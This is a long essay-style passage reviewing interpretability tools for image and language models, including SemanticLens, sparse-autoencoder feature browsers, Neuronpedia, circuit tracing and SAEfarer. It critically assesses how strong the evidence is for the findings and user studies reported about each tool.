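This pattern was common. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two before the output, typically one for the object and one for its surroundings. Convolutional networks and transformers differed mostly near the end, where the strength of the links varied more in transformers. In the graph for "tow truck", more than half of ResNet-50's late concepts showed background, compared with only one late concept in MViT, a transformer. This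 comparison covers a single class, so it is only weak evidence that transformers rely less on backgrounds.

Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to investigate the network's mistakes. ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, so they cut the photograph into regions and checked whether each was closer to a concept in the tricycle graph or the rickshaw graph. The wheels and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but most regions, including the folding hood and the background, were closer to rickshaw concepts. In a photograph of a church that the network classified as a vault, the door matched the church graph, while the area around it matched the vault graph.

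The researchers are right to say only that these regions "may cause" the errors. A photograph that the network classifies as a rickshaw will have rickshaw-like activations in the late layers, whatever the cause. They could have painted over the hood and rerun the network on the photograph, or looked at tricycles with hoods that the network classified correctly. Both findings are therefore at the first level.

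The paper calls the concepts human-interpretable but reports no study in which people judged them. It presents the graphs as figures and describes no interactive interface. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and a graph of every layer takes about 36 hours, which would make it impractical to generate one on demand.

The paper reports no outside users either. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) points out that VCC doesn't fully explain which parts of the network produce a concept. Someone would need that information to repair the rickshaw error. Kowal and colleagues also warn that methods like theirs may give users a false sense of security.

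### Searching a network with words

A user of the Deep Visualization Toolbox had to look through thousands of channels to find an interesting one. With SemanticLens, users can search by typing a word instead, as Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Several of them had also developed CRP.

SemanticLens describes a network using a second model, such as CLIP, which was trained on images and text. CLIP turns each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, a point in an embedding space where pictures lie close to phrases that describe them. For each neuron in the network, SemanticLens collects the photographs that activate it most strongly and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant parts. It then represents the neuron by the average of the crops' CLIP points. For networks trained on ImageNet, 30 photographs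 per neuron were enough for a stable average.

When a user searches for a word, the program converts it into a point too and ranks the neurons by

score = cos(word, neuron) − cos(empty phrase, neuron)

where cos measures how closely two points agree in direction. The subtraction is needed because some neurons are fairly similar to any text. If a neuron scores 0.27 for "watermark" and 0.20 for the empty phrase, the result is 0.07. Another neuron with 0.28 and 0.25 gets only 0.03, although it was more similar to the word itself.

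Searching a version of ResNet-50 for "person" turned up a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. Searching for "watermark" turned up neurons for text over an image, which earlier researchers had found more or less by chance. The program can also label every neuron from a list of words and plot the neurons with UMAP. More than a hundred neurons were related to dogs, but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford.

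These searches test the network only indirectly, through how CLIP represents a few photographs. If CLIP doesn't distinguish Angus from other black cattle, the search may miss a neuron that does. Dreyer and colleagues give a related example. CLIP represents the stripes of a zebra and of a boarfish similarly, but the stripes may have quite different functions in a network that distinguishes the two animals.

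### Auditing oxen and shovels

For an audit, the user writes one list of concepts the network should use for a class and another of concepts it shouldn't. The program compares each neuron with both lists and uses CRP to estimate how much the neuron matters to the class. It leaves neurons that match neither list for the user to inspect by hand.

For "ox", the expected concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. ResNet-50 used these, but it also used neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers traced the unexpected concepts to the training photographs, many of which showed farmers ploughing with oxen. They describe neuron 179 of the same layer once as responding to long-furred animals on green grass and once as responding to an Indian person. It may respond to both, or one of the neuron numbers may be a mistake.

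They tested the finding with images from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The images contained the unwanted concepts but no ox. When only one concept was present, the "ox" score was lower than for real photographs of oxen in more than 98% of comparisons. When a person, a cart and palm trees appeared together, the share fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. The finding therefore reaches the second level, though being in the top five is much less serious than being the top answer.

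Dreyer and colleagues repeated the first part of the audit for 26 more ImageNet classes and found unwanted or background concepts in all of them. These included snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The results depend heavily on the lists, because someone had to decide that snow is not a valid sign of a shovel. Most of these findings are at the first level, because the audit shows that a neuron contributes to a score but not that the network would fail without it.

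### Repairing a skin-cancer classifier

The most complete case concerns a VGG-16 network trained to recognize melanoma in photographs of skin. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on such photographs. They based the list of valid concepts on a rule dermatologists use, which covers a spot's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time. Their list of unwanted concepts included rulers, plasters and red skin, which earlier studies had reported as problems.

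The network had neurons for all of these. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards the answer "other" (not melanoma), while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. This would alarm a doctor, since a plaster gives no information about the mole beside it.

The researchers tried two repairs. They deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, without further training. Separately, they removed training photographs that contained the unwanted items, added artificial versions of the items to other photographs at random, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test photographs, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

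They then pasted rulers and plasters cut from real photographs into the clean test images, or tinted the skin red. After the deletion, the network was still very sensitive to these changes. Red skin lowered its accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining made it much less sensitive.

This finding reaches the fourth level, and the failed repair is as informative as the successful one. Deleting every neuron the program had labelled as unwanted left most of the problem in place, so the network must have carried the same information elsewhere. A user who looked only at the display might have thought the problem was solved.

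It is less clear how much SemanticLens contributed to the successful repair. It helped the researchers find the photographs to remove, but they already knew about rulers, plasters and red skin from earlier work and could have added artificial ones without SemanticLens. They did not compare their network with one retrained using only this earlier knowledge.

### The browser demo and its users

More than 218 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in studies for SemanticLens, but they judged sets of example images and did not use the tool. The researchers wanted to know whether computed scores could replace human ratings of how clear a neuron is. Their clarity score is the average CLIP similarity between all pairs of a neuron's example images. This score and two others, which measure similarity between concepts and unrelated meanings within a neuron, had correlations above 0.74 with people's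 judgements.

Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, links to a public live demo where visitors can search a network, read descriptions of its neurons and check how interpretable they are. The page doesn't list the audits among the demo's functions. According to the documentation, the demo includes several networks that the developers have already processed, and programmers can install the library to study their own.

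A later version, which *X-SYS* (2026) presents as an example of how to build interactive explanation systems, adds a way to test a finding. One view maps the neurons, and the other lets the user steer them and watch the prediction change. In the example given, a medical model misclassifies a photograph of a melanoma when the word "regular" is written on it. A user could notice a neuron and check its effect in the same tool, which wasn't possible in Summit or ConceptExplainer.

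The SemanticLens paper reports no users outside the research team. The tool's developers wrote the word lists, chose the networks and produced all the findings about oxen, shovels and melanoma. A useful trial would give the melanoma network to dermatologists or engineers who had not read the earlier studies, and record whether they searched for "ruler" or "plaster" without a hint.

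## 2023–2026: browsing the features of language models

Users of SemanticLens find neurons by typing a word and then judge them from photographs, whereas users of a browser for language models judge them from pieces of text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately with a set of neurons.

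Single neurons in language models are usually hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Superposition may also explain GoogLeNet's unit for cats, foxes and car bodies.

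### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few parts. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activations at one place in it, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

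z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and f is usually ReLU or a variant, which sets low values to zero. Each feature is a column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the corresponding number in z is how active that feature is.

Many different sums can reproduce the same activations, so training also has to favour sums with few active features. Bricken and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the total feature activation:

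loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, with a total of 7. It can also use 5 times the third feature alone, with a total of 5. The penalty favours the second solution, so a user sees one active feature instead of two. Other designs skip the penalty and simply limit how many features can be active for each token.

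Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers examined one with 4,096 most closely. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, whether or not people can understand those features, so someone still has to look at each one and work out what it responds to.

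Looking at every feature by hand takes far too long. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and a common set of autoencoders provides 16,384 features for each, or 425,984 in total. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 7,100 hours, or more than three working years, to look at them all. Templeton (2026) and 25 co-authors, in work that first appeared in 2024, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. At the same pace, looking at 34 million features would take about 280 working years.

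### What the laboratories published

Bricken and colleagues published three browsers with their paper. The first has a page for every feature from 90 autoencoders, showing text that activates it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The second shows which features are active on each token in 25 texts. The third is a UMAP map of 4,608 features from two of the autoencoders. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) write in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that they believe this was the first tool for ranking and exploring autoencoder features.

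Google PAIR, a research group at Google, later made a searchable map of 16,384 Gemma features with labels written by a language model. Many of the features were related to programming, probably because of Gemma's training data. The interpretability company Goodfire released a desktop interface for browsing Llama 3's features and steering the model, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire declared the interface deprecated in February 2026, so observations made with it will be harder for others to repeat.

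The best-known feature, from Claude 3 Sonnet, is one that Anthropic describes as sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. In the post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader objects that the label describes only the strongest activations, since the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. The reader worries that such labels give a false sense of security.

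Kerrigan and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that sorts news articles. The strongest examples of one feature were about nuclear weapons, and weaker ones were about international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to other uses of the word "shuttle", including a person being shuttled away from neglect. A user who reads only the top examples will often give a feature too narrow a name.

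### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began partly as a game with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Half of the more than 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and turned the site into a platform for researchers.

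By October 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data and let users search 50 million features and other directions. It hosts releases from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic, among others. Each feature's page shows the text that activates it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active, and lets users test their own text. Users can also search feature descriptions by meaning, or enter a sentence to find the features it activates most. Programs can do all of this through an interface that Lin launched in March 2024.

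A language model writes most of the descriptions. Neuronpedia ran 36,864 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long, through Gemma. GPT-4o-mini then read the examples that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a short explanation. The sample contains about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that is active once in 50 million tokens would probably have no examples. Activation atlases can miss rare responses for the same reason.

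Lin does not report a study of how well users interpret what they see. The evidence that Neuronpedia is useful is that other people build on it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) acknowledges it for making the paper's first explorations and experiments possible, and two newer feature browsers use its data. Adoption by researchers is better evidence of usefulness than a questionnaire because they had alternatives, but it doesn't show whether they interpret the features correctly.

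### Steering

Users of Neuronpedia can also steer a model, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. The program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at the chosen layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

In the example with two neurons, adding the third feature at strength 5 changes (3, 4) to (6, 8). Adding it at strength −5 changes (3, 4) to (0, 0), which removes the feature. The user then compares the text the model writes with and without the change.

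Examples can show that a feature is active on text about bridges, but steering tests whether the feature also affects what the model writes. Templeton reports that steering with features of Claude 3 Sonnet changed the model's behaviour in ways that fit their interpretations. However, high strengths can push activations far beyond what ordinary text produces, and the model may then behave in ways it otherwise never would. Even simple baselines steer models better than these features do, according to the title of AxBench, a Stanford University benchmark hosted on Neuronpedia.

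### ConceptViz: from a word to a feature

To find a model's feature for plants, a user has to choose a layer, search for candidate features, and check that they respond as their descriptions suggest. *ConceptViz* (2025), developed at Zhejiang University, combines these steps in one interface. It was demonstrated on Gemma-2-2b, using features and descriptions from Neuronpedia.

The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests clearer wordings. An embedding model converts the query and every feature's description into lists of 3,072 numbers, which the program compares by cosine similarity. To recommend a layer, the program finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features across the whole model that best match the query. It ranks the layers by how many features they contribute to each of these three sets, then puts the layer with the lowest average rank first.

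Next, the user opens a UMAP plot of that layer's feature descriptions, where a pin marks the query. The program groups the descriptions into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far she zooms in, and labels each cluster with its most distinctive words.

So far, the program has searched only the descriptions, so the user can easily miss a badly described feature. The later steps use the feature itself. One view shows the words the feature promotes and a matrix of example texts, each placed by how strongly it activates the feature and how closely its meaning matches the description. If the description is good, most texts lie near the diagonal. A text with a high activation and a poor match may reveal something the description leaves out. The user can then type their own text to see which tokens activate the feature, and use the feature to steer the model.

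In the paper's first scenario, an expert searches for "plant". After she accepts a more detailed query about cultivation and agriculture, the program recommends one of the earlier layers, and she chooses layer 4. In a cluster about the environment, she finds feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature promotes words such as "plant", "plants" and "planted", which fits the description. But she finds that in one text, which lies far from the diagonal, "plant" means a factory.

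The feature therefore seems to respond mainly to the word, although the description mentions only vegetation. She confirms this by entering new text containing "plant". She then steers the model with the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Raising the feature produces more plants and botanical words, and lowering it moves the text towards the surroundings and the narrator's feelings. She concludes that the feature represents both the word and its botanical meaning.

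The factory example is a good use of the matrix, and testing new text brings the finding to the second of the four levels, even though the test was run in the same tool. The steering result is weaker evidence because a story about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway, so the prompt would not show whether the feature also promotes factories. A prompt about workers arriving for the night shift would have been fairer.

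In the second scenario, another expert finds a feature for superheroes, number 6610 in layer 11. It responds strongly to superhero names, and raising it makes the model complete "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange. The expert then asks which other features are active on "Superman" and "Batman". One of them, number 12945, responds to unrelated topics. Another, 9638, responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Chinese hero Sun Wukong. The expert concludes that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. The results support the conclusion about 9638, but the one about 6610 depends on how that feature responds to Hercules, which the description of the scenario doesn't include.

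### Twelve students rate ConceptViz

The developers recruited 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had taken part in research on language models. Three had experience in explainability, and all knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes on a guided task to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a subject of their choice, such as food or history, aiming to find and check at least one meaningful feature. A questionnaire and an interview followed.

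Average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. One student thought steering was the best-designed part. Another said it sometimes took several attempts to learn anything useful from steering, and that the map didn't always clearly separate features related to the query from the rest.

The paper reports no score for correctness. The guided task was meant to test participants' proficiency, but the results do not include which features they chose, how many chose the same one, or how long they took. The developers also write that many participants discovered unexpected feature behaviour, but they do not list the discoveries, so a reader can't tell whether the students found a surprise like the factory one or only a feature they had not expected to exist.

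The study didn't compare ConceptViz with Neuronpedia either. Neuronpedia supplied the example texts, activations and descriptions, but nobody did the task with its own search, which also finds features by meaning. This comparison would have been easy to set up, because the guided task has an answer that researchers can score. They could run 100 sentences about negative emotions and 100 neutral ones through the model and measure how well each student's chosen feature separates them. The study is good evidence that students with some background liked ConceptViz, but it can't show whether they found better features than they would have found with Neuronpedia.

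### Curated concepts and overlapping neighbourhoods

A map of all the features in a layer includes many that mean little to people. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that starts from a list of concepts and shows only the features that match it. One list contains 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. A language model compiled the other, which contains 1,683 academic topics in eight disciplines.

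For each concept, the tool searches Neuronpedia for features with similar descriptions and by default keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The search covers about 65,000 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2b. A bar chart shows how many concepts it found in each layer, and the user picks a layer to explore.

The tool shows the selected features on a UMAP map, which can distort distances, and beside it as a graph built with a method called ball mapper. Ball mapper draws balls of equal radius centred on some of the points until every point is covered. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a point. For example, if four features lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 5 and the radius is 1, balls around 0, 2 and 5 cover them all. The first two balls share the feature at position 1, so their nodes are linked, and the third node stands alone. The graph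 uses distances in the original space, so similar features can't end up far apart merely because the screen has two dimensions.

The radius still matters because larger balls produce fewer nodes and more links. The tool estimates a radius from the distances between features, then reduces it by a tenth at a time until no node exceeds a size limit, which is five features by default. A user can adjust the settings and check whether a link remains.

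Yan and colleagues found two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space, although the UMAP map distorted how close they were. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones. A search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in every layer, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

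They also compared how the everyday concepts were arranged across layers. On the UMAP maps, the features formed one dense group in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers, and a more mixed arrangement in the final layers. The researchers suggest that the model begins with general representations, specializes them, and later combines them. The ball mapper graph showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers instead of two. The displayed features differ from layer to layer, depending on which descriptions pass the threshold, so part of the pattern may come from the descriptions and not from the model.

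All of these observations are at the first of the four levels. The researchers did the exploring themselves, report no user study, and did not steer the model with any of the features they describe. They name the quality of the automatic descriptions as the main limitation.

### Concept Explorer and the labels it depends on

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that organizes all the features so that users can browse them without a search query. It arranges the features in levels, from broad to specific.

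The program arranges features into levels using HUMAP, a method that links each feature to its nearest neighbours, as UMAP does, and turns the links into probabilities. If a feature has links of weight 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, a random walk from that feature follows them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The program runs many of these walks and keeps the most visited features as landmarks, which form the next, coarser level. It then repeats the procedure to build further levels. Each landmark stands for a region of features below it, which the user can open on a new map. A small region may indicate a rare or unusual feature.

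The researchers tried Concept Explorer on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, collected the 16 strongest examples for each feature, and asked GPT-5 mini to describe it. Concept Explorer maps these descriptions, while Yan and colleagues' graph uses the features' directions. Two features with similar descriptions can therefore appear close together on Concept Explorer's map even if they affect the model very differently.

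In a cluster about punctuation, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a feature for dashes and list markers. They also opened a landmark that stood for 20 features and found groups of features for programming symbols, list separators, and placeholders such as double angle brackets.

At least part of the last group was probably created by the labelling prompt, in which the researchers put double angle brackets around the token that had activated a feature. Several of the descriptions GPT-5 mini wrote mention these brackets as if they were part of the original text, and one describes "interface/command tokens highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The features themselves may have nothing to do with brackets. A user can find such errors by testing a few sentences without brackets, but only if the tool lets her run the model. The description of Concept Explorer mentions explanations and example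 texts, but no way to run the model.

The paper's only evaluation is this one use case, which the researchers carried out themselves. They report no user study and no comparison with searching or browsing on an existing site, so the claim that the map reveals features existing methods would miss remains untested.

### Prompt graphs

A feature browser shows what each feature responds to, but not how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for drawing the steps that lead to an answer for one prompt, in a diagram called a prompt graph. Every link in a prompt graph measures an effect on that particular answer, whereas Summit's class graphs count active channels over many photographs.

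The researchers at Anthropic began by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the output of a model's MLPs instead of reproducing one layer's activations. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to follow. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

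To study one prompt, the program adds a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that both give exactly the same output. It also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

link from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to feature t, its link to t is the product, 1.0. If another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, its link is −0.6. With no other links, feature t receives 0.4 and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The interfaces from 2018 used a similar product to estimate each channel's contribution, but the estimate was approximate across several layers. Here the links add up exactly to the feature's input, but they describe the replacement model and not necessarily the original.

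Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program removes nodes and links that have little influence on the answer. With the standard settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer. Users follow a path through the graph, look at example texts for each feature, label the features, and group similar ones by hand. Its developers acknowledge that the viewer takes time to learn.

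### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both. Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and a more direct route also led from Dallas to "Austin".

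The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with words that were not capitals.

In the strongest test, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and it contained features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. The finding clearly reaches the second level, with more specific evidence than most earlier tools produced.

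Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", the model wrote a line ending with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that it chose the rhyme when it reached the last word, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the last word, while doing the same at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

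### How far the checks go

Interventions can mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which ordinary text would never produce. They also hold the activations in the earlier layers fixed during the change. The direct effects in those layers are therefore certain to agree with the graph, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. For this reason, they give the most weight to changes in the model's output. As a further safeguard, they named and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

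They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from this quarter. Few papers in this field report a success rate. Carter and colleagues, for example, did not count how many of the odd-looking icons in their activation atlases had failed as patches. Most graphs that users draw for their own prompts will probably be unsatisfying.

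Another limitation is that the graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence on the model's abbreviation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team has since released a version of circuit tracing with interpretable attention, which Neuronpedia hosts.

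### Graphs outside Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that applies the method to open models. The library computes a graph, opens it in the same viewer, and lets users check what the graph shows by setting features to new values. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, which supports Neuronpedia. People who don't write code can make graphs on Neuronpedia's website, which has a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2b as an example.

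Grouping the features by hand soon became a bottleneck. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model formed the groups from the feature descriptions. By automatic measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as people's. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas.

Of these projects, this one comes closest to having a program do the browsing. The researchers also tried the groups for open-ended exploration, as a proof of concept. The result for the 100 prompts is encouraging, but the researchers knew which step to look for, and finding a group with the right label doesn't show that the model needs that group. The automatic measures share a weakness with the SmolLM2 labels, because a language model may rate a plausible but wrong description as good. An automated browser would also have to run the interventions and discard the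 groups that fail them.

### SAEfarer and the errors of a classifier

Engineers often want to know why a model makes mistakes, but a list of thousands of features doesn't help much. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer for language models that classify text, and demonstrated it on one that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, or science and technology. Their autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight are active for each token.

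For every feature, SAEfarer collects the articles in which at least one token activates it, and tabulates their true classes against the model's answers. Users can then rank features by the share of their articles that show a particular mistake. For example, if a feature is active in 200 articles, and 30 of them are science articles that the model labelled as business, the feature scores 15% for that mistake. If it ranks near the top, the user can open it and see what the articles have in common. Users can therefore start from an error, which Neuronpedia and ConceptViz don't offer.

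Five doctoral students who do research on interpretability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. They first answered practice questions that checked whether they could read the displays, then explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. The tool averaged 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". The paper describes their opinions of the tool in detail but doesn't list their conclusions about the classifier.

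Some participants noticed features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong, because SAEfarer showed only a few words of the article around each token. ConceptExplainer's users had been able to open the photographs labelled "tiger cat" and see tigers. A feature's activation could also change when someone copied an excerpt into SAEfarer's test box, because the rest of the article had influenced the original activation.

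Participants also wanted to see all the features active in a text, and to look at groups of features. One said the autoencoders weren't very good and would limit the tool. Users who can't make sense of a feature can't easily tell whether the problem lies in the classifier, the autoencoder or their own interpretation.

Two of the three researchers work at the bank Capital One, but the participants were all students, and Kerrigan and colleagues did not assess how practitioners would use the tool on their own models over a longer period. They also point out that the rankings show only correlations, so a feature can be common in misclassified articles without causing the mistakes. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns more broadly that features can be useful for building a classifier or controlling a model without revealing how the original model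 computes its answers. The SAEfarer study did not include the simple check of removing the feature from the activations of the misclassified articles and counting how many the model then gets right.

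## 2020–2026: how the evaluations themselves were judged

Five doctoral students tried SAEfarer, a typical number of participants for this field. Since 2020, researchers have examined what such evaluations measured, who took part and whether the results supported the papers' claims. These studies cover visual analytics for machine learning as a whole, of which browsers of neurons and concepts are a small part.

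According to *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper about ethics approval, 74.1% of the papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, involved human participants. This figure covers participation of any kind, so it doesn't show how many of the papers tested whether a tool helped.

### Crediting the right part

*Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a workshop at IEEE VIS 2019 on systems in which a person and a learning algorithm work on a task together through a display. More than 80 people attended.

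Their main difficulty is what they call the attribution problem. When researchers test such a system as a whole and the results improve, they can't tell whether the improvement came from the algorithm, the user's expertise or the interaction between the two. The CNNVis repair has this problem because the expert who made it had helped design the tool and used a standard remedy.

The alternative is to test versions of the system with different parts missing. Boukhelifa and colleagues warn that this makes studies complicated and may remove the back-and-forth that produces insights. Such tests should be easier for most of the browsers in this history, because the network stays the same while people look at it.

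Different definitions of success can also conflict. Agronomists who used an interactive system to build formulas for biological processes sometimes gave up accuracy for a formula they could understand. Boukhelifa and colleagues also cite evidence that an update that makes a model more accurate can lead people to make worse decisions if the model no longer behaves as they expect.

They make a similar point about trust. A good system should lead people to accept a model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. If a questionnaire asks only how much people trust a system, the most trusted system scores best, even if people trust it when it is wrong.

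Sperrle and colleagues found that papers often motivated a tool with a human benefit, such as trust, and then evaluated something else. About 35% of the studies also didn't report how participants learned to use the tool, so readers can't tell whether poor results came from the tool or from a lack of practice. Their checklist for future studies includes asking how researchers will verify that participants understand the tasks.

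### What 52 papers reported

In 2023, Subramonyam and Hullman asked what happened after someone learned something from a tool. They started with 414 papers and kept the 76 that presented an interactive visualization, explained how it could change some part of a machine-learning system, stated design goals and included an evaluation. They analysed 52 of these, spending two to three hours on each. The sample includes CNNVis, ActiVis, Summit, NeuroCartography and ConceptExplainer.

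For each insight in a paper, they recorded whether anyone had acted on it, who had acted, and whether the paper described the result.

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| – at least one of them by an expert | 15 |
| – only by the paper's authors | 12 |
| Only an action that someone could take | 15 |
| No action | 10 |
| The effect of an action on the model or the work around it | 19 |

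A few of the paper's percentages don't match its counts, so the counts are safer to use. For example, the paper gives the 42 papers with any action, taken or proposed, as 82.7% of the sample, but the correct figure is 80.8%.

Of the 52 papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample, 33 offered no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything. This is a poor result, because they had limited the sample to papers about changing machine-learning systems. CNNVis is the only one of the five tools in this history with a reported case of an expert repairing a network and measuring the result.

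The table has no row for checks outside the tool, the second of the four levels of finding. Subramonyam and Hullman mention only a couple of papers whose authors tested whether an insight held up, for example with other inputs or another kind of network. More often, the papers relied on an expert's judgement or quoted what the expert said while thinking aloud.

A claim can also grow stronger as people repeat it. Subramonyam and Hullman describe an analyst using Summit to verify that the network tells black bears from brown bears by colour, as people do. Summit's developers had been more cautious, and nobody had tested the claim by changing the bears' colour in the images.

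### The same experts and the same data

Forty of the 52 papers (76.9%) involved experts in working out what the tool should do. Few explained how they chose the experts or what the experts knew. In three papers, the authors themselves were expert participants. Several used the same people to design a tool and to evaluate it, so the tool probably suits those people better than others.

The papers were also vague about what users need to know. One described a fictional user who did not understand complex models, then had her use a tool that required interpreting residuals and parameter weights.

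All 52 papers contained a case study or a walkthrough of the tool, and 34 collected users' opinions. Only eight measured how well users performed. Many of the demonstrations used datasets that researchers know well, including ImageNet (9 papers), CIFAR-10 (7) and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits (6). A familiar dataset makes results easier to check, but the tool may then only show people what they already know. The CNNVis developers had found MNIST too simple to reveal much about how to diagnose or improve a network.

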